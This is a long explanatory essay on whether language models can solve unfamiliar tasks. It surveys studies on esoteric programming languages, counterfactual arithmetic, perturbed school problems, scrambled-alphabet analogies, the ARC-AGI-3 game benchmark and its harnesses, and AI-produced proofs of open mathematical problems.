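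*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up study, found quite different results. It gave models the same problems in four of the five languages, but in a harness that let them edit files, run programs without limit and reuse earlier work. They could submit up to three answers to each problem. The table compares the scores, in percent, of the two models that took part in both studies.

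| Language | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4, with tools | Kimi K2.5, one attempt | Kimi K2.5, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 went from almost total failure to almost total success with no additional pretraining, so its first scores were not a fixed limit on what it could do outside its training distribution. Kimi K2.5's results show that tools alone were not enough.

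The strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing the unfamiliar language themselves. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. A person writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember what every memory cell contains, whereas in Python the cells can have names.

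When the researchers prohibited this strategy, Claude's score on Brainfuck fell from 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 36 percent of the problems by writing Brainfuck directly, compared with 2.5 percent in the first study. The ability to run and revise its programs probably accounts for much of that difference, though the set-ups differed in other ways too.

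Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the strategy to weaker models. Given a written description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. Given a small library of Python code for building Brainfuck programs, without any solutions to the test problems, it solved 64. As with the Kalamang grammar, explanation helped much less than material the model could use directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained little even from the library, going from 4 problems to 7.

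The best models succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and the problems were standard exercises such as sorting numbers. A defender of the training distribution argument could cite both facts. But the argument predicts that models will fail in the unfamiliar situation, and these models worked around it on their own, since their instructions did not suggest Python.

### A known method carried out for hundreds of steps

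Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the study behind Marcus's "knockout blow", tested whether models could carry out a long procedure. Giving the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not help, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for their results on that puzzle.

The step calculation from the card game suggests that a constant rate of slips is a poor explanation here as well. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. A model that completes 127 moves 80 percent of the time gets each move right about 99.8 percent of the time. At that rate, it should complete 255 moves about 64 percent of the time. The model that came close to 80 percent with seven discs almost never succeeded with eight, so something other than the number of moves must have changed. The Apple researchers found that beyond a certain difficulty, models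 even began to reason less, although they had room to reason more.

Critics, including the researcher Alex Lawsen, replied that the test partly measured how much models could or would write. At ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 discs takes about 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Some responses included a statement that the list was being cut short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, models produced correct ones. This shows that they had the method, but writing such a program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so it doesn't test how models handle unfamiliar problems. The objection about length is weaker for eight discs, where the moves take only about 2,550 tokens.

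Another objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' answers as failures. This invalidates the results for the largest puzzles but not those for three pairs, where a model failed to find an 11-move solution even though it could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi. The researchers suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. If so, the study found a gap in training coverage for river crossing and a failure to carry out a known method for the Tower of Hanoi.

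### Arithmetic in base 9 and other changed rules

Base 9 has no digit 9, so you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 = 81. In base 9 the answer is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A model that has learned how carrying works should need only a small adjustment, while one that has memorized ordinary sums will struggle.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks in this way. For each task, they also asked easier questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9, to check that the model had understood the change. The table gives GPT-4's results in percent when they told it to work step by step.

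| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule score | Understanding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

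The chess score is close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but often could not carry it through a whole task. (The check is easier than the task, so it cannot show exactly which step went wrong.)

GPT-4's accuracy seems to depend more on how common a rule is than on how close it is to the usual one. It did better in base 16, which programmers often use, than in base 9 or base 11, although both are closer to base 10. This fits the training distribution argument, but Wu and colleagues also found that a few worked examples closed much of the gap. Accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 percent with no examples to 67.0 with two and 88.4 with sixteen. In base 8, one example raised it from 60.2 to 97.3 percent. Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must have had a fairly general method of addition that it did not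 reliably use without examples.

Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expected people to do worse under changed rules when short of time, though not when they had time to think and revise. They also pointed out that some changed tasks may be harder. A musician asked to name the seventh note of a familiar tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes an extra step.

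### Common tasks and common answers

Models are also sensitive to how common the answer is, even when the rule is the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, predicted this from the nature of pretraining. A network trained to predict likely text should be biased towards likely text even when probability is irrelevant to the task.

One of their tests was to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 2, which is no harder but rare. A bias towards likely answers could also cause errors. Suppose that, judging by the coded letters alone, the correct word is 20 times as likely as a similar one, but the similar word is 100 times as common in ordinary text. A model that combines both kinds of evidence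 will rate the wrong word 5 times as likely as the correct one. A person can decode the word letter by letter without knowing how common it is.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had largely disappeared. For example, the model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words in 99.9 percent of cases, almost as often as it formed ordinary ones. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with the letter *i*, the model did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

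The effect of common answers was more persistent. Accuracy on the coded messages ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely, and o1-preview also used more tokens on unlikely ones. Pretraining had biased the model toward likely answers, which interfered with applying the decoding rule. A gap in its knowledge of the code doesn't explain the difference, because the rule was the same throughout.

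### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each, giving 5,000 questions that required the same reasoning as the originals. A harder set added two relevant clauses to each question, and another added a remark that sounded relevant but was not. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

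| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Most of the 25 models scored lower with new names and numbers, which could mean that the original questions had leaked into their training data. But Desi Ivanova and colleagues later disputed the statistics. The original study treated a model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, although another 100 questions would have given a somewhat different score. For a score of 96 percent, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100), or about 2 points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could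 be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

The drop caused by irrelevant remarks is far too large for this objection to explain. Missing facts are also an unlikely cause, because each problem contained everything a solver needed. Showing Llama 3 eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, did not restore its score. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training problems rarely contain irrelevant information, so models learn to turn every number into an operation. If they are right, a narrow range of training problems caused a reasoning gap, and more varied problems might reduce it.

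However, some of the remarks were ambiguous. One problem asks how much more a customer's loaves cost than their muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A careful person might well subtract the donated items. The researchers wrote that a school pupil with real understanding would not be confused by a change of names, but they did not measure this. The weaknesses were already smaller in the better models in the study. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the numbers changed, and o1-preview handled the longer problems that Phi-3-mini could not.

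### Scrambled alphabets and a comparison with people

The alphabet tests have both human scores and results from late 2026. They began with a claim by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu that GPT-3 could solve new analogy problems about as well as university students. In a typical problem, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must say what i j k l becomes. Most people answer i j k m.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), objected that such problems might resemble text on the web. They kept the problems but supplied a scrambled alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n j. In the simpler versions, the last letter moves one place along this alphabet, so x y l k becomes x y l w and b f z t becomes b f z n. In harder versions, the last letter moves two places, so b f z t becomes b f z j. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did markedly worse on these problems.

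Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 263 people and three GPT models on several scrambled alphabets. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent whether or not the alphabet was familiar. The models scored lower, with GPT-4 averaging 45 percent, and their scores fell as the alphabet became less familiar. Both people and GPT-4 did worse on more complex problems. When a problem needed one further generalization, such as from letters to numbers, people averaged 36 percent and GPT-4 27 percent. With three further generalizations, they averaged 26 and 20 percent.

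Lewis and Mitchell found a clearer contrast in puzzles where a grid of digits follows a pattern and one cell is blank. When the blank was in the usual bottom right corner, GPT-4 scored 81 percent and people scored 72 percent. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4 scored 48 percent and people scored 77 percent. Replacing the digits with symbols made no difference to GPT-4 or people. GPT-4 always identified the blank's position when asked, so it had not misread the grid.

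Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the alphabet problems require counting positions in a list, which language models are notoriously bad at. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters, it did about as well as people. People also did worse when letters moved two places instead of one. Many of GPT-4's mistakes followed a sensible alternative rule, as did a similar share of people's.

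Both sides agree that GPT-4 failed without tools, and the alphabet was in the prompt, so neither can attribute the failure to missing knowledge. They disagree about which step failed. Webb and colleagues' experiment does not quite isolate counting, because GPT-4 usually reasoned in writing before answering when it had code, but had to give only the answer when it did not. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could generally name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, which makes counting a less convincing explanation for problems that need only the next letter. Testing each step separately, with and without written reasoning, would have given better evidence about which step failed than either study did.

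Newer models have made part of the dispute obsolete, because the best one now handles an unfamiliar alphabet far better than people, whose flexibility was supposed to set them apart. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 99.2 percent right when letters moved one place and 97.3 percent when they moved two. In an earlier study, people got 51.5 percent of the two-place problems right.

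Other models still perform worse. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 58.7 percent on the one-place problems and 29.5 percent on the two-place ones, and several models had trouble finding and correcting a letter that was out of sequence. GPT-5.4's accuracy varied with how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

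## Unfamiliar games with no instructions

The tests described so far gave models either the rules of a task or examples of them. A person in a new situation often has neither and must find out how things work by trying them. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games released in March 2026, tests whether AI systems can do the same. No leading model scored above 0.5 percent at its release, but one had scored 99.9 percent by September.

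### Intelligence as efficient learning

The games grew out of a 2019 proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet. Most tests measure skill, but a developer can produce skill at a single task by training a system extensively on that task. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose a person reaches a certain standard at chess after 50 games and a program reaches it after five million. They would have the same chess rating, but Chollet would call the person more intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

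His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is. People need about 30 seconds for each, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did badly even as they grew larger, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first language models to make real progress. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the first test and 95.8 percent on the second.

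The foundation suspects that developers trained their models on puzzles of this kind, deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle is no longer very new to the model. The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles represent each colour by a digit. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code, but Gemini wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the code. This strongly suggests that its training data contained ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score.

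Moderate scores on these puzzles do not require broad pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on only ARC puzzles for an hour and a half. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33 percent on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on an ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

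### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 handmade games. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration and keeps 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other 55 for a competition.

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy and introduces the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

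The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless by excluding letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on objects, simple geometry, intuitive physics such as bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate programs. They also checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the first.

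Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games on this rule, but a typical person does not finish them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the records of play to estimate that the average tester would score 48 percent.

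The score depends on how many moves a model needs. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it:

level score = min(1.15, baseline moves / model's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 20, it scores 0.25 for the level. If it takes 100, it scores 0.01. Reasoning and tool use between moves are free. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (As printed, the formula allows a level score of up to 1.32, although the report's text gives the maximum as 1.15.)

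Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game is the smaller of these two numbers:

(weights of completed levels) / (all weights)

(sum of weight × level score) / (all weights)

In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A model that completes the first three levels at the baseline pace scores 6/15, or 40 percent. If it needs twice as many moves, it scores 10 percent. The total score is the average over all games.

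This formula severely penalizes slow learners. A model that finished every game in four times as many moves as the baseline would score about 6 percent. A low score could mean that a model needs many moves to finish games or that it rarely finishes them.

### Why models failed in the spring

In March, the scores on hidden games were 0.50 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for xAI's Grok-4.20. Later in the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of these two models and their written reasoning. AI tools compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings, which showed that slowness was not the main problem.

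Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus had found by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container and then pour to copy a target pattern. This is a reasoning gap, because Opus had found both facts itself.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout and wasted moves testing that theory. Pretraining did harm in these cases, since a model that had never read about Breakout could not have made this mistake. McCoy and colleagues found a similar error in models decoding text, which favored likely words over the correct solution.

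Sometimes a model won a level without working out its rules. Opus completed the opening level of one game in 37 moves after wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing things and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets, never recovered, and scored 2 percent for the game.

### From 1.5 to 100 percent

Scores began to rise in June, when ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a record of 1.5 percent. The table gives the leading models' official scores since then, in percent. ARC Prize's standard harness carries over only the notes a model writes from one turn to the next. Its "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

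| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

(ARC Prize's list does not name the harness for Fable 5.2's higher score, but it was presumably the adapter. Opus 5 might have done better with more time to reason, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one effort setting.)

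The newer models also played differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a private shorthand in which Astra recorded rules, positions and plans. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It lists, in order, changes to two mechanisms that Astra named by their colour numbers. The models in the spring had observed such mechanisms but rarely used what they observed to make a plan.

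With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Combined with the squared formula, this may explain why the scores jumped so suddenly.

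Many smaller models have not made this jump. In October, ARC Prize listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5, 81.7 and 2.6 percent. So a model can do well on the grid puzzles and still do badly on the games. This gap fits the suspicion that developers trained on the puzzle format, but it could also arise because the games require a model to explore and keep track of a long series of moves.

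### Memory and reasoning

A language model's only information about earlier turns is what the harness gives it. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the standard harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its hidden reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. That is room for about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each, while a game can run to hundreds. OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarizes old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

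ARC Prize's tests of Astra on the hidden games provide a more detailed comparison. The table shows Astra's percentage scores at each reasoning effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so a gap in training coverage cannot explain the difference in its scores. It had the knowledge it needed to play almost perfectly. In the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points, presumably because it had to work out much of the game again before each move. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter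 and reasoning effort set to none than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

Much of what the adapter preserves is earlier reasoning, so it doesn't follow that memory can replace reasoning. Even with effort set to none, a model can write out its reasoning in its visible replies. This might explain why Astra did better at that setting than at low effort in the standard harness, which keeps only visible text.

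The fairer score depends on what one wants to compare. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter matches the conditions of the human tests more closely. ARC Prize replies that its standard harness supplies all the information a player needs, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for this test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

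However, the harness explains only part of the rise. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier, while Astra scored 99.9 percent on the hidden ones.

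Better harnesses also greatly raised the older models' scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game on which it scored below 80, and the researchers kept the better result. They reported 99 percent on the public games with no change to either model's weights. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent.

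Hidden games are a better test than public ones because a designer who has seen the public games can build a harness around what they require. The technical report describes harnesses that researchers built with three public games in mind. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of the game TR87 but left it at 0 on another game, BP35. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not generalize, but the Duke harness did help with at least one game its designers had not targeted, since TR87 was not among the three games the report names.

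Results from the 2026 competition, which uses hidden games, suggest that general tools can perform well. When the first round of prizes was awarded in the summer, ARC Prize reported that the leading team, Tufa Labs, had found that its model did worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The team won the final with 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that reached 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard without internet access. The model tested guesses about the rules with short series of moves and recorded in files which ones it had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but after six hours one of the selected submissions switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning.

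### How new the games were, and how realistic

Keeping the games secret does not rule out domain contamination, because anyone can study the 25 public games and write thousands more in the same style. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, and one prizewinner in the summer found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones. Training on close imitations of the public games would therefore probably not be enough to do well on the hidden ones. Training on a wide variety of invented games might be, since the regression models that trained on a wide enough range of tasks also handled tasks very different from those they had trained on.

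OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained such games. The colour code in Gemini's reasoning is evidence about a different model and the older puzzles. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's view that general intelligence means solving any new task independently, without special training for it. By that standard, Astra's score would mean less if OpenAI did train it for these games. But even a specially trained model would have had to work out the rules of each hidden game during play.

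The games are also simpler than most real situations. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Each game has a fixed goal that the player can eventually recognize. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of whether systems can come up with new ideas, in early 2027.

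Cost is another limitation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but at roughly 20 to 27 times the price. The official score doesn't include cost because it is based only on moves.

### What the rise reveals about pretraining

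If the training distribution argument is right, a neural network should fail at a hidden game with no instructions. That prediction looked right in March but no longer did by September. *ARC-AGI-3*, in its April version, still maintained that AI systems could reason well only on subjects that their training covered and where answers could be checked exactly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had also described leading models' reasoning as limited by what their knowledge covered. Either this view was too pessimistic, or developers have since extended the coverage to games like these.

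Each hidden game was a new task made of familiar parts, such as objects, switches, gravity and goals, which appear in many descriptions of other games. Astra's success is therefore strong evidence that networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. It doesn't contradict Howard's version of the argument, which allows for such combinations.

Broad pretraining was not enough by itself, since the models that scored below 1 percent in the spring had it too, and it sometimes misled them. Something else must have changed by September, and more reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. It is harder to say whether broad pretraining was necessary. In a 2025 trial competition with three hidden games, the winning entry was a small image network that learned which actions changed the screen. It scored 12.58 percent without a language model, mainly by trying many actions and sometimes winning by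 chance.

The official score cannot settle this because it measures only what happens after a game begins. It leaves out what Astra had already learned in training, as well as the human testers' years of experience with objects and, in many cases, video games. A model can therefore look like a very efficient learner partly because it already knows a great deal.

The way Astra played is the best sign that earlier knowledge helped. In one test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. When it met a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. The best models had used a similar approach with Brainfuck, writing Python programs to generate the code. These skills plausibly came from pretraining data, which contain a lot of algebra and programming, but later training on programming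 tasks could also have strengthened them. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to pretrain two models, one without the material on games and programming, give both the same later training, and compare them on the hidden games.

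## Questions whose answers did not yet exist: open mathematics and future events

Nobody knows the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem, or how a future event will turn out, when a model's training ends, whereas ARC-AGI-3's designers knew how to win every game in it. The training data therefore cannot contain the answer, unless a solution to the mathematical problem sits unnoticed in an obscure paper, which is unlikely if experts have pursued the problem for decades. Such questions avoid the contamination auditors found in ordinary benchmarks, where training data included copied or reworded test questions.

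Training data can contain the methods for answering a question before the answer exists. A new theorem may need only textbook techniques, and next year's election will resemble earlier ones. Success on such questions shows that a model can do more than repeat answers. Whether it can go beyond the methods it learned is harder to establish and requires examining the proofs.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

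djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year brought four. Mentions measure a problem's fame, which is not the same as its difficulty, but famous problems are the ones on which many capable people have already failed. Not all the recent solutions came from AI alone. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician worked with the model.

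Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar figure for the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, of which 78, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. These figures do not support playing down the results on the grounds that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine can do by searching many objects for one that refutes a general claim. Some counterexamples also do not come from a search. Hadwiger's conjecture relates the number of colours a network needs to its structure, and the AI refutation described in *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) proves that a counterexample exists without producing one.

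The failures are less visible. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems, according to Leech and colleagues, and the 372 results worth releasing covered about 9 percent of them. OpenAI counted 63 percent of those results as full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems attempted. The other attempts are hard to interpret. The model may have lacked an idea, reasoned badly, or run out of time, since each result took on average only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

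More than one company's models can do this. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Both proofs show that computing the permanent, a function of an n × n grid of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Anthropic's lower bound grows roughly as exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's as exp((log n)^(5/4)).

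### What was new in the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, concerns puzzles with many variables. Each variable takes one of k labels, and each constraint links two variables in such a way that the label of one fixes the label of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find: try each label for one variable and follow the constraints from there. The conjecture is about puzzles that are only nearly solvable. For any small ε, given enough labels, it states that the following two cases are NP-hard to tell apart (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check):

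- some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints
- no assignment satisfies more than a share ε

The conjecture matters because, if it is true, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard for a whole range of optimization problems, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that in January 2026 he still thought a proof was 10 to 20 years away. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof, with a version that Lean accepts.

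Hardness proofs of this type translate a problem already known to be hard into a puzzle. The translation replaces each label with a long codeword and adds constraints that compare the codeword at two positions, one a slightly altered ("noisy") version of the other. The code and its noise test together form a gadget that must meet two competing requirements. Valid codewords must pass almost every comparison, since otherwise a solvable puzzle would appear unsolvable, while a table of values that encodes no real label must fail most comparisons.

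People had made partial progress in 2018 by proving the related 2-to-2 conjecture, in which each constraint leaves two possible labels instead of one. This implied a weaker form of Unique Games, in which an assignment satisfies half of the constraints instead of nearly all. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) describes how the proof combined work by several overlapping groups. The last piece, by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, dealt with the Grassmann graph, a network whose points are subspaces. It characterized the sets of points that a random step is unusually likely to stay inside.

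According to Xie, the AI proof uses a theorem from that line of work unchanged. Xie classifies the gadget as new. Its codewords come from a large hidden space of values, and a nonlinear decoder turns each hidden value into a label. The noise changes the hidden value but rarely alters the label, so honest codewords pass. Yet the same noise shows up in every family of linear functions that captures enough of the output, as the older theorem requires. The decoder presumably had to be nonlinear because the noise would have disturbed a linear one too.

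Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, came to a similar view on the night of the release. In text messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", different from both the long code and the short code of earlier work. But she found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. She still thought there might be a proof that uses a more natural code.

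Her messages record a first impression. Xie's verdicts are provisional and come from AI readings of the papers. In that survey, "new" means that the search found no precedent, even if all the parts are classical. But she and the survey agree about which piece was new, and she knew the earlier codes very well. How close people already were also matters. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of an AI proof on 11 September, and that three computer scientists then rushed out a milestone result of their own.

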